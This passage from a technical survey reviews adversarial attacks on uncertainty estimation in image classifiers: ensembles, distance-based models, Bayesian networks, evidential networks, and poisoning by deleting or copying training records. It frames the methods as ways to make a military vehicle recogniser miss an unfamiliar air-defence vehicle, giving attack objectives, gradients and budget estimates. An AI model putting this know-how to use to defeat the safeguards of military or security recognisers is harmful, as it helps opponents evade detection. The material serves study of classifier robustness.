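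Disagreement between an ensemble's members may not measure unfamiliarity. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves, for two idealised kinds of training, that the disagreement depends on the training procedure and not on the ensemble's lack of knowledge. In the kind closest to an ordinary deep ensemble, the disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* also finds that ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, but it finds that this seems to be most of the epistemic uncertainty, which would explain why ensembles work. If the first paper is right, an attacker can probably remove the disagreement without making the vehicle meaningfully resemble a known type.

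To move all the members, the attacker runs PGD on their average. In the three-network example the two types are tied, so the attacker can pick either, say the troop carrier. Maximising the average probability p of that type has the drawback of mostly moving the undecided network, because each network's probability responds to its raw scores in proportion to p(1 − p), which gives weights of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. Maximising the average of ln p instead gives weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the attack pushes hardest on the network that favours the howitzer.

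A simplified calculation shows how much extra budget this takes. Suppose that each network's margin for the troop carrier responds linearly to the pixels, that all the gradients have the same length, and that any two have a cosine similarity of c. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Raising all M margins by a given amount then takes an L2 budget larger than that for one network by a factor of

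√( M / [1 + (M − 1)c] )

For five networks with c = 0.5, the factor is 1.29. If the gradients are at right angles (c = 0), it is only 2.24, because a picture has thousands of pixel values and the attacker can add a separate pattern for each network. The factor rises steeply only if the gradients partly oppose each other. It reaches 5 at c = −0.2, and at c = −0.25 the gradients cancel and no small change to the picture helps the attacker against all five networks.

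In *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) attacked an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10. Its members had been hardened by adversarial training, which uses attacked images as well as clean ones. The researchers paired each test photograph with an image of random noise, then altered the noise until every member gave it almost the same raw scores as the photograph. The ensemble could then distinguish the noise from the photographs no better than by guessing (AUROC 0.500).

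This attack defeats mutual information as well as total entropy, because any score computed from the members' outputs must be nearly the same for the noise as for the photograph. The attacker could adjust 3,072 pixel values and had to match only 50 or 60 raw scores (the paper reports six networks but lists five). But the L2 budget of 10 allowed an average change of about 46 brightness steps per value, which doesn't matter in a picture of noise but would be obvious in a picture of a vehicle.

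A more recent attack, described in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, targets the ensemble's entropy. The paper treats the members of a deep ensemble as samples from a Bayesian network, so its attack on Bayesian networks needs hardly any changes. It presents the ensemble result only as a chart, which makes the result hard to compare with other tests.

### Distance after the network has processed the image

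DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification) turns distance into a score with a radial basis function. In its simplest form, if d is the distance in feature space between an image and the central point of a class, the value for that class is

K = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is a length scale. K is 1 at the central point, 0.61 at a distance of one σ and about 0.01 at three. The class with the highest K is the prediction, and an image with a low K for every class should raise the flag. Ledda and colleagues argue that this direct link between prediction and uncertainty makes DUQ less robust.

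DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation) and SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process) use a neural network to extract features from an image and pass them to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from the image's similarity to the training examples. Its uncertainty grows as the image becomes less similar to them. Both designs also constrain the feature extractor, because training could otherwise give an unfamiliar vehicle the same features as a troop carrier, and the Gaussian process could not distinguish the two. SNGP uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances.

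That limit does not by itself prevent a faint change in the pixels from moving the features a long way. In a common design, each layer adds a correction to its input. If the correction can stretch distances by a factor of at most 0.9, the whole layer multiplies the distance between two images by somewhere between 0.1 and 1.9. Ten such layers could multiply it by anything from one ten-billionth to about 613, though real networks rarely get near either extreme.

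A second reason is that feature space is much smaller than image space. Liang and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, a standard image network that reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 features. Many different images must therefore share the same features. For a single linear layer z = Wx with more inputs than outputs, some directions η satisfy Wη = 0, so adding any multiple of η to the image leaves z unchanged, even if the image becomes unrecognisable.

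They found such images in a full network by starting from an unfamiliar picture and using gradient descent to minimise the squared distance between its features and those of a chosen familiar one. From a single chest X-ray, they made 1,000 versions, each matched to a different ImageNet photograph. Most of the feature errors were below 0.1% of the largest feature value. Changes to each image were limited to an L2 budget of 5, which averages about three brightness steps per pixel value at that image size. Scoring the images by largest softmax probability gave an AUROC of 0.643 for the X-ray and 0.500 for random noise, though the noise had a budget four times as large.

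Liang and colleagues attacked a detector that averages Mahalanobis distances over several layers of a network, but they did not attack DUQ, DUE or SNGP. When the attack started from random noise with an L2 budget of 10 and targeted the distance score itself, the detector's AUROC was 0.500 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Using several layers does not help much if the attacker can include all of them when computing the attack.

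### An early test of four designs

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, compared deep ensembles, DUQ, DUE and SNGP under the same kind of attack. They assumed full knowledge of each model and used PGD to raise confidence in the leading class, updating their choice of class at every step. Their attack is nearly the same as the Stabilizing Attack that Ledda and colleagues published a year later.

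One set of models learned handwritten digits from MNIST and then had to reject NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in different fonts. The other set learned CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles and had to reject SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The models accepted an image only if their confidence was at least 0.9. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.1 to 0.3 for the letters and 0.016 to 0.063 (about 4 to 16 brightness steps) for the house numbers.

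The first table gives the share of unfamiliar letters that each model rejected, along with its average entropy.

| Model | Rejected, no attack | Rejected at 0.1 | Rejected at 0.2 | Rejected at 0.3 | Entropy, no attack | Entropy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Ensemble, adversarially trained at 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
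| Ensemble, adversarially trained at 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| DUQ | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| DUE | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| SNGP | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.22 | 0.23 |

The second gives the same figures for the house numbers. Zeng and colleagues' tables give two different values for one of the plain ensemble's results, so both appear.

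| Model | Rejected, no attack | Rejected at 0.016 | Rejected at 0.031 | Rejected at 0.063 | Entropy, no attack | Entropy at 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.53 | 0.43 or 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble, adversarially trained at 0.016 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.01 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble, adversarially trained at 0.031 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
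| DUQ | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| DUE | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| SNGP | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

SNGP lost almost all of its ability to recognize images of house numbers as unfamiliar at the smallest attack budget. In one example, DUE's confidence that a photograph of a "4" showed an airplane rose from about 50% to more than 90% after an attack with a budget of 0.031.

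The models' ranking depends on the dataset. DUE was the weakest model on letters but one of the strongest on house numbers. DUQ was fairly robust on letters at the smallest budget but failed badly on house numbers at the larger ones. The results therefore give little reason to prefer one of these designs over another for a vehicle recogniser.

The plain ensemble accepted more than half of the letters even without an attack, so its rejection rate had less room to fall than SNGP's. Its much smaller drop therefore does not show that it is more robust. DUQ rejected more letters under attack at 0.1 than the plain ensemble did with no attack.

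The ensembles may also have faced a weaker attack. Zeng and colleagues trained the hardened ensembles on images from a one-step attack, and they write that they also used a single step to attack the ensembles, to make the comparison fair. But their table captions give ten iterations for every model, so the comparison can't show that ensembles are harder to attack.

The house-number results suggest that the single-step account is correct. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a well-run attack should never get worse as the budget grows. Yet the plain ensemble's rejection rate rose to 0.76 at the largest budget, well above its rate without an attack. One long step along the gradient could easily cause this, because the gradient is accurate only near the image, so a long step can overshoot the region where the ensemble is confident.

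Zeng and colleagues instead suggest that the best budget differs between datasets. But Galil and El-Yaniv saw a similar result when they attacked an ensemble of five ResNet50s through substitute ResNet50s. Their method also takes one step, which is shortened if it changes the label, and it did slightly more damage with a budget of 0.005 than with 0.05 whenever the ensemble accepted more than 45% of the images. Ledda and colleagues' 150-step attack, by contrast, made an ensemble fail completely with a budget of 8/255 (0.031).

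Adversarial training seemed to help. The ensemble trained at 0.031 still rejected 70% of the house numbers at the largest budget, compared with 4% for DUQ. But the same doubt about the number of steps applies, and the hardened ensembles had trained against the same kind of one-step attack that they probably faced in the test.

The test sets also contained only unfamiliar images, so a model that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 1.00 in both tables. The hardened ensembles may have been better at recognising novelty, or they may just have been less confident about everything, including the familiar images that an operator needs them to accept. AUROC would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, because it compares the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images.

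DUQ's figures need separate caution because its outputs are not probabilities, and Zeng and colleagues normalised them before applying the threshold. Suppose this meant dividing each value by the total, and that an image has K = 0.010 for the nearest class and 0.001 for all the others combined. Its features are about three σ from the nearest central point, so it should count as unfamiliar. After normalisation, however, its confidence is 0.010 / 0.011 = 0.91, and it passes. An attack could then succeed by moving an image away from the other classes without bringing it near any class. This might partly explain why DUQ rejected only 13% of the house numbers at a budget of 0.031, while Ledda and colleagues found that the same budget did not completely ruin its distance scores. The two studies also used different unfamiliar images.

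### Ensembles trained to disagree

If ensembles are vulnerable because their members share weaknesses, engineers could train the members to have different ones. Most methods for doing this aim to stop label attacks from transferring from one network to another. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that black-box attacks commonly rely on this transfer.

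Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP) rewards members for giving different probabilities to the classes that are not in the lead. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) gives the reward as

α · H + β · log(ED)

which the training procedure subtracts from the usual loss. H is the entropy of the prediction, ED measures the diversity of the members' other probabilities, and α and β set the weights. Two networks might both call a picture a troop carrier, for example, while one gives the rest of its probability to the tank and the other to the howitzer. This probably offers little protection against a suppression attack. Once the attack has pushed the leading class to 97% in every network, only 3% is left for them to disagree about. Even against label attacks, *TRS* (2021) reports that ADP is vulnerable if the attacker runs enough iterations for the attack to converge.

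Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL), from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), acts on the quantity c in the budget calculation above. For every pair of members a and b, it computes the cosine similarity of their loss gradients and combines the results:

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(∇J_a, ∇J_b) )

Training adds this term to the usual loss, with a weight that trades accuracy on clean images for robustness. The gradients are computed on labelled training images, so the procedure doesn't force them to differ on an air-defence vehicle the ensemble has never encountered. *TRS* combines a similar penalty with smoother members. According to *Learning from Peers* (2025), *TRS* encourages gradients at right angles, which in the simplified calculation would raise the budget for five networks by a factor of only 2.24.

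*DVERGE* (2020) instead tries to give each member different fragile features, meaning ones that a small perturbation can change. It compares several ensembles under white-box label attacks with increasing perturbation budgets. At the smallest budget, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 38.8% for an eight-member GAL ensemble and from 91.1% to 56.5% for an eight-member DVERGE ensemble. With three members, accuracy under the same attack was 9.3% for GAL and 37.4% for DVERGE. At the largest budget, all these ensembles were at or near zero. Combining DVERGE with adversarial training kept the eight-member ensemble at 72.3% at the smallest budget, but its accuracy fell to 3.1% at the largest.

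Few studies seem to have tested how well diversity training protects an uncertainty score. Ensemble members that rely on different features might disagree more about an unfamiliar vehicle, so an attacker would have more disagreement to remove. But the label attacks misled these ensembles on images they had classified correctly, which is probably harder than suppressing the uncertainty flag on an unfamiliar vehicle.

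## Attacks on Bayesian networks

An attacker who has copied a deep ensemble knows every network the picture has to mislead. A Bayesian neural network uses new weights drawn at random for each prediction, so the attacker can't know exactly which networks will process the picture. Some researchers argued that this randomness makes Bayesian networks naturally resistant to attack, but later tests found little sign of it. Those tests used digits, letters, clothing and small photographs, and the work on training data described at the end used tables of numbers. None of this research used military imagery.

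### From one set of weights to many

Engineers start with a prior, a distribution over the weights w that they choose before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior, p(w | D), which favours weights that explain the data well. The prediction for a picture x averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a neural network, so software draws S sets of weights and averages their outputs:

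p(y | x, D) ≈ [p(y | x, w_1) + … + p(y | x, w_S)] / S

An ensemble's prediction has the same form, so entropy and mutual information work in the same way here.

The main methods differ in how they obtain the weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces samples that approach the true posterior the longer it runs. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, call it the gold standard, but it works only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, often an independent normal distribution for each weight, and adjusts q to maximise

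E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards weights that explain the training data. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior and penalises that difference. Maximising the expression brings q as close to the posterior as its simple form allows. Monte Carlo dropout, which the landmine classifier used, is also a form of variational inference, in which each random dropout pattern acts as one set of weights.

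### The argument that averaging resists attack

PGD needs a gradient to follow. If networks drawn from the posterior have gradients that point in opposing directions, these can cancel out when averaged, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) relies on a result of this kind, as does an earlier paper by Carbone and colleagues. Feng and colleagues accept the theory but point out that the averaged gradient vanishes only in the limit of infinite training data, and only for pictures on the data manifold, the surface in image space where the training data lie.

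Neither condition fits the air-defence vehicle. Any real training set is finite, and this one contains no pictures of the vehicle, so a picture of it may well lie off the manifold. Even if the theory described real networks perfectly, its guarantee would cover only pictures of the five known types.

Feng and colleagues found errors in the code behind the published experiments. On handwritten digits, a network trained with HMC had reportedly kept 97.0% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, and one trained with variational inference had kept 93.8%. When they corrected the code and ran the attack again, accuracy fell to 2.2% and 0.07%, respectively.

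They found three faults that weakened the attack. Very large raw scores had caused numerical overflow, which made the gradient exactly zero for many pictures, so PGD left those pictures unchanged. The code averaged the networks' gradients instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction. It also applied softmax twice, which badly distorted the loss. If a network gives one of ten digits a probability of 100%, a second softmax reduces that to 23%.

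Smith and Gal claimed in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty from dropout could reveal attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax in that work too, along with wrongly cropped images and statistics that leaked between test images. With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty.

### Getting a gradient from a random model

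An attack computed from the gradient for a single set of weights targets a network that the defender will probably never draw again. Attackers can avoid this problem by averaging over several draws of the weights at every step, as Ledda and colleagues did. Feng and colleagues used ten draws per step, tested the result on predictions averaged over 100 draws, and found that the attack did not need more than ten.

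Feng and colleagues advise attacking the loss of the averaged prediction rather than the average of the sampled networks' losses, because the average loss can rise sharply without changing the label. Suppose that a label attack tries to raise the loss, −ln p, for a vehicle's true type, and that three sampled networks each give that type a probability of 0.9. Driving one of those probabilities down to 0.0001 raises the average loss from 0.11 to 3.14, but the averaged prediction still gives the true type 60%, so the label doesn't change.

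The same inequality helps the attacker in a suppression attack, because the loss of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the networks' average loss. If the attacker reduces the average loss for "troop carrier" to 0.05, the averaged probability must be at least e^−0.05, or 95%. The networks must also nearly agree. With three networks, no single loss can exceed 0.15, so each network assigns "troop carrier" a probability of at least 86%.

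*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) had already used this approach against Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector. The detector ran each picture through the network 30 times with random dropout, added up the variances of the outputs and flagged the picture if the total passed a threshold. It caught 96% of digits altered by two simple attacks, with a false alarm rate below 1%. It also caught 75% of digits and 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs altered by a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector.

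Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack merged the classifier and the detector into one function, but the detector still caught 60% of the attack's adversarial examples. The attack used a constant to balance the size of the perturbation against its success, and the uncertainty score varied too widely for any single constant to work. They then stopped attacking the score and fixed a number of random dropout patterns, which gave them a set of ordinary networks, and minimised the sum of those networks' usual losses. If all these networks confidently assigned an input to the same wrong class, a network with a new random pattern would very likely do so too, and the variance would be small. This attack achieved the 98% success rate that Ledda and colleagues cite.

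Defeating this detector required larger changes to the images. The average L2 change to a digit rose from 2.05 to 3.68, or about 33 brightness steps per pixel, which is close to visible. For CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, but that is only about five steps per pixel value, which Carlini and Wagner judged imperceptible. They considered this detector the only one of the ten they tested that was not completely broken. They found that misleading a randomised network is about as hard as making an attack that transfers to a network the attacker has never seen, which is normally harder than attacking a known model.

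These images were familiar, and the attack also had to make the network misclassify them, so dropout may add less difficulty for the air-defence vehicle's crew.

### Unfamiliar images

Feng and colleagues also tested attacks that perturb only unfamiliar images, to lower the network's total uncertainty about them. Networks trained on digits had to reject pictures of clothing, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had to reject house numbers. Half the images in each test set were unfamiliar. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 in the clothing images and 8/255 in the house-number images.

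The table gives average selective accuracy, the share of accepted images with a correct label, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Every accepted unfamiliar image counts as an error, and random rejection would score about 50%.

| Method | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, one step | Clothing, 40 steps | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, one step | House numbers, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
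| HMC | 83.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 55.2 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| Variational inference on weights | 83.9 | 48.2 | 18.0 | 79.2 | 73.0 | 15.3 |
| Variational inference on functions | 84.1 | 60.0 | 15.5 | 80.5 | 78.2 | 15.2 |

The last method applies variational inference to the functions the weights produce, and Feng and colleagues consider it the state of the art.

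These numbers are easier to interpret alongside the highest and lowest possible averages. Suppose the classifier labels every familiar image correctly. If it rejects the unfamiliar half first, its accuracy at rejection rate r is 0.5 / (1 − r) until it reaches 100%, and the average over all rates is 0.5 + 0.5 ln 2, or 84.7%. If it rejects the familiar half first, the average is 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2, or 15.3%. Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5% and 12.5% because they treat the curves as straight lines. By the exact calculation, the networks were nearly perfect at rejecting clothing before the attack, and the attack on house numbers lowered the average about as far as possible, with the models rejecting almost every familiar photograph before any house number.

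On the house numbers, a one-step attack alone would also have wrongly suggested that these networks were robust. This makes it more likely that Zeng and colleagues' ensembles, which probably faced a one-step attack, were less robust than they seemed. Random noise of similar size had almost no effect on any of the scores.

HMC resisted the attacks best. Its score of 47.2 is slightly worse than random rejection but well above the minimum, which might mean that a more accurate posterior is harder to attack. The evidence for this is thin, since the HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and among the other methods the supposed state of the art did worst on clothing after 40 steps. No one knows how a large network trained with HMC would behave, because training one takes a supercomputer.

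To disguise a tank as a fuel truck, the attacker has to change the label as well as lower the uncertainty. Feng and colleagues designed a two-stage attack that takes 40 steps to change the label, then 40 to lower the uncertainty within the same budget. In a test on dropout networks with equal numbers of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, it reduced average selective accuracy to 19.7%. The 40 label steps alone reduced it to 22.9%, while a single step left it at 77.0%. As with CLIP, a long enough label attack also suppressed the flag.

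### Steering the prediction towards a target

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, by Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, takes a more general approach. The attacker chooses a desired output and changes the input until the model's output comes close to it. One version of the attack targets a single expected value, and the other targets the whole predictive distribution. Both assume full knowledge of the model, though the paper also tests attackers with partial knowledge.

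The first version targets the expected value of some function g of the input and the label:

μ(x′) = E[g(x′, y)]

where x′ is the altered input and the expectation is over the posterior predictive distribution. If G* is the value that the attacker wants, the attack minimises

J(x′) = ‖μ(x′) − G*‖²

within the attack budget. For images, g can be a list with a 1 for the label and 0 for every other class, which makes μ the list of predicted probabilities. An attacker who wants high entropy sets G* to equal probabilities. For low entropy, the obvious target is 1 for the leading class and 0 for the rest.

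The gradient is

∇J = 2 (μ − G*)ᵀ ∇μ

with

∇μ = E[ ∇g + g · ∇ln p(y | x′, w) ]

where the expectation is over random weights and random labels. The logarithm is there because a randomly drawn label has no gradient with respect to the pixels, but its probability does. In the image case g doesn't depend on the pixels, so the ∇g term is zero. Arce and colleagues estimate μ and ∇μ from separate random samples. If they used the same samples for both, the errors in the two estimates would be correlated and would bias their product.

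In the earlier three-type example, the air-defence vehicle had probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 for the troop carrier, howitzer and tank. With a target of (1, 0, 0), the gradients of J with respect to one network's raw scores are about −0.43, +0.26 and +0.18. The attack therefore raises the troop carrier's score and lowers the howitzer's score the most, much as the Stabilizing Attack does.

In the second version, the attacker specifies a complete target distribution, p_A, and minimises its KL divergence from the model's prediction. This amounts to minimising

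−E_A[ ln p(y | x′, D) ]

where the labels now come from the target distribution. If p_A puts all its probability on class c, the objective is −ln p(c | x′, D), the loss of the averaged prediction for that class. For image classification, then, this attack is the Stabilizing Attack applied to a Bayesian average. The generality is more useful for models that predict a quantity, where an attacker might want to halve the stated margin of error and leave the estimate alone.

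Its gradient is harder to estimate because it contains a ratio of two averages over the weights:

−E_A[ E_w[∇p(y | x′, w)] / E_w[p(y | x′, w)] ]

Suppose two equally likely networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same class. Dividing by their average, 0.5, means multiplying by 2. An attacker who drew one network at a time would divide by 0.9 or 0.1, which means multiplying by about 1.1 or 10, for an average of about 5.6. Larger samples reduce this bias but don't eliminate it.

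Arce and colleagues remove the bias in the gradient estimate with multilevel Monte Carlo. The lowest level uses a small number of weight samples, and each higher level doubles the number. At each higher level, the method computes a correction by taking the estimate from all the samples and subtracting the average of two estimates that each use half of them. The exact gradient is the lowest-level estimate plus all the corrections. The attack picks a few levels at random, favouring those with fewer samples, and divides each result by the probability of picking its level. This gives the exact gradient on average, and the expected number of samples stays finite if the higher levels are picked rarely enough.

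Both versions of the attack were tested on a Bayesian network trained on MNIST digits with variational inference. The unfamiliar images were notMNIST letters, and the perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 0.5. Before the attack, the network's predictions had low entropy for digits and high entropy for letters. At the 0.5 limit, the attacks that lowered the entropy for letters nearly removed this difference. When the network kept only its most certain predictions on an equal mix of digits and letters, its accuracy was much lower than before the attack at every threshold.

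The two versions lowered the entropy of letters about equally well. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, possibly because disagreement among some of the sampled networks is enough to raise entropy, while low entropy requires nearly all of them to be confident of the same class. If so, an opponent could more easily flood analysts with false flags than hide a vehicle from them.

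If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows an average change of fewer than five brightness steps per pixel. The clothing test's limit of 0.3 per pixel allows an L2 change of up to 8.4, about 17 times as much. But the network in this experiment had only two hidden layers of ten units, or about 8,000 weights, compared with roughly 11 million in ResNet-18. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to ten numbers, so the attacker has to control only those ten. The experiment shows that the method works, but it provides almost no evidence about the budget needed against a large network. The house-number test, which used ResNet-18, is better evidence on larger networks.

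### Changing the training data

Someone with access to the training data could make the model overconfident without touching any picture that it later receives. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied an attacker who can only delete or copy genuine records. If record i appears n_i times, the posterior for the model's parameters θ becomes

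p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(d_1 | θ)^n_1 · … · p(d_N | θ)^n_N

A record's count is 0 if the attacker has deleted it and 2 if they have copied it once. The attacker chooses a target posterior and seeks counts that minimise its KL divergence from the poisoned posterior, with a limit on the total number of changes. The gradient for each count is the record's average log-likelihood under the poisoned posterior minus its average under the target. The attacker therefore copies records that fit the target better than the poisoned posterior and deletes those that fit it worse.

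In one experiment, the attacker targeted only uncertainty. The model was a straight line fitted to 100 simulated points, and the attacker tried to change the standard deviation of the slope's posterior, which started at 0.048. Making 25 changes doubled the standard deviation, and making 40 nearly tripled it. Shrinking it was harder, and 35 or more changes reduced it by only about a quarter.

The formula for the slope helps to explain the difference. With a weak prior, the standard deviation is about

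σ / √(n_1 x_1² + … + n_N x_N²)

where σ is the noise level and x_i is the horizontal position of point i. Points far from the centre contribute most to the sum. If the positions follow a normal distribution, as they did here, the most extreme quarter accounts for about 72% of it. Deleting those points leaves 28%, which multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.9. Copying has much less effect. If no point may appear more than twice, even copying all of them only doubles the sum, which reduces the standard deviation by 29% as long as the noise level stays the same.

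Deleting extreme outliers can also make a model more certain, because it lowers the estimated noise. Carreau and colleagues attacked an analysis of a Mexican microcredit trial with 16,560 businesses. They aimed to alter its conclusion about profits, but 20 changes to the data also cut the standard deviation of the estimated effect from 6.02 to 3.22. An attacker of a vehicle recogniser might similarly delete blurred or badly labelled pictures of known types. That would be harder to notice than copying, since engineers can search a collection for duplicates but can't easily see what is missing.

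Carreau and colleagues tested only simple statistical models, not neural networks. They chose models whose individual parameters have a clear meaning, which a network's weights usually lack. A narrower posterior over a network's weights would probably reduce disagreement about an unfamiliar vehicle, but also about every other picture, so engineers who test the recogniser on unfamiliar objects before using it might notice.

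## Attacks on evidential networks

An evidential network produces an uncertainty score in a single pass, which suits equipment with little computing power. An ensemble needs several networks to produce one, and a Bayesian network needs many random passes. Sensoy and colleagues, whose work the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored, reported that an evidential network's uncertainty rises under attacks meant to change the predicted label. But when Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the uncertainty score itself, it fell. All the experiments used digits, public photographs or readings from electric drives, not military imagery, and the vehicle examples are invented.

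### From evidence to uncertainty

For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, and S is their total:

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α_1 + … + α_K

The expected probability of class k, and the uncertainty, are then

p(k) = α_k / S

u = K / S

Later papers call u the vacuity. It falls from one towards zero as the evidence grows.

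Suppose a recogniser knows four types: the troop carrier, howitzer, tank and rocket launcher. Shown an air-defence vehicle, it outputs evidence of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for them respectively. Adding 1 for each type gives a total, S, of 6, so the troop carrier's probability is 2/6, or 0.33, and the vacuity is 4/6, or 0.67. A vacuity threshold of 0.3 would therefore flag the vehicle as unfamiliar. An attack then raises only the troop carrier's evidence, to 36. S becomes 41, the vacuity falls to 0.10 and the troop carrier's probability rises to 0.90. Raising the evidence to about 8.3 would have been enough to bring the vacuity down to the threshold.

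Vacuity depends only on the total evidence, not on how it is divided among the types. If the attack spread the same 35 units equally over all four types, the vacuity would still be 0.10, but the highest probability would be only 0.26. A flag based on vacuity alone would miss this case, even though the network can't identify the vehicle. A second check on the highest probability would catch it, but would not catch the output with all the extra evidence on the troop carrier.

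### Why evidence can rise away from the training data

Sensoy and colleagues train the network to minimise this loss, added up over the training images:

Σ_k [ (y_k − p(k))² + p(k)(1 − p(k)) / (S + 1) ] + λ · KL

y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first term is the squared error of the probabilities, and the second is their variance under the Dirichlet distribution. The KL term resets the true class's parameter to 1, then measures how far the resulting distribution is from one with no evidence. Its weight λ grows from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024), evidential methods commonly add this term to suppress evidence for the wrong classes.

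Suppose a training picture shows a howitzer. If the network gives the howitzer 2 units of evidence and the other types none, the loss is 0.43. With 36 units the loss is 0.01, so training encourages large amounts of evidence for familiar vehicles. The KL term does not limit that evidence, because it ignores evidence for the true class. If the network gives the 36 units to the troop carrier instead, the first two terms total 1.8 and the KL term, at full weight, adds 6.3.

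This heavy penalty for misplaced evidence applies only to training pictures. No training picture shows the air-defence vehicle, so the network can give it 36 units of evidence for "troop carrier" without penalty.

In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) describe high uncertainty far from the training data as an intended effect of the KL term. Some evidence from unattacked images supports this. Sensoy and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes, including trucks, and tested it on the other five, including automobiles. It was much more uncertain about the unfamiliar classes than the other methods were. But the network learned this behavior from its training images, and the loss doesn't enforce it anywhere else, so an attacker only has to find a change within the perturbation budget that makes uncertainty low.

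*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) found that several existing evidential methods gave relatively high evidence to out-of-distribution inputs even without an attacker. The paper suggests that meaningless perturbations can overstimulate a network's filters and make its features abnormally large. If the network's last layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, doubling the features doubles every raw score. In some designs, the evidence is the exponential of the raw score, so doubling a score from 2 to 4 raises the evidence from about 7.4 to 55.

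Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks applies only partly to evidential networks. As an input moves outwards along a straight line, each raw score eventually changes at a constant rate. If any score keeps rising, its evidence grows without limit and the vacuity approaches zero, but if all of them keep falling, the evidence disappears and the vacuity approaches one. Softmax has no equivalent of the second outcome, so evidential networks have an advantage, at least on inputs that an attacker has not chosen to produce the first.

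### Tests that attacked the label

Sensoy and colleagues attacked their networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. On digits, a dropout network kept the highest accuracy but was overconfident in its mistakes, while the evidential network was very uncertain about its own. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, the evidential network was also more uncertain about its wrong answers than the other methods were. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) repeated the claim in general terms, stating that the method produces less evidence on adversarial examples.

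Much of the result is probably due to FGSM targeting the prediction. Suppose a familiar howitzer starts with 36 units of evidence for the correct type, which gives a vacuity of 0.10. A label attack has to remove most of that evidence. If it cuts the howitzer's evidence to 3 and raises the troop carrier's to 4, the label changes, but S falls to 11 and the vacuity rises to 0.36, so the attack itself triggers the uncertainty flag. The air-defence vehicle has no correct evidence to remove, so its crew only needs to add evidence, which always lowers the vacuity.

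Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the approach to networks that predict quantities. Their network estimated the distance to every point in photographs of indoor scenes. They used FGSM to increase the error in those distances, and the network's uncertainty rose as the attack got stronger. They add that they aren't proposing a defence against state-of-the-art attacks.

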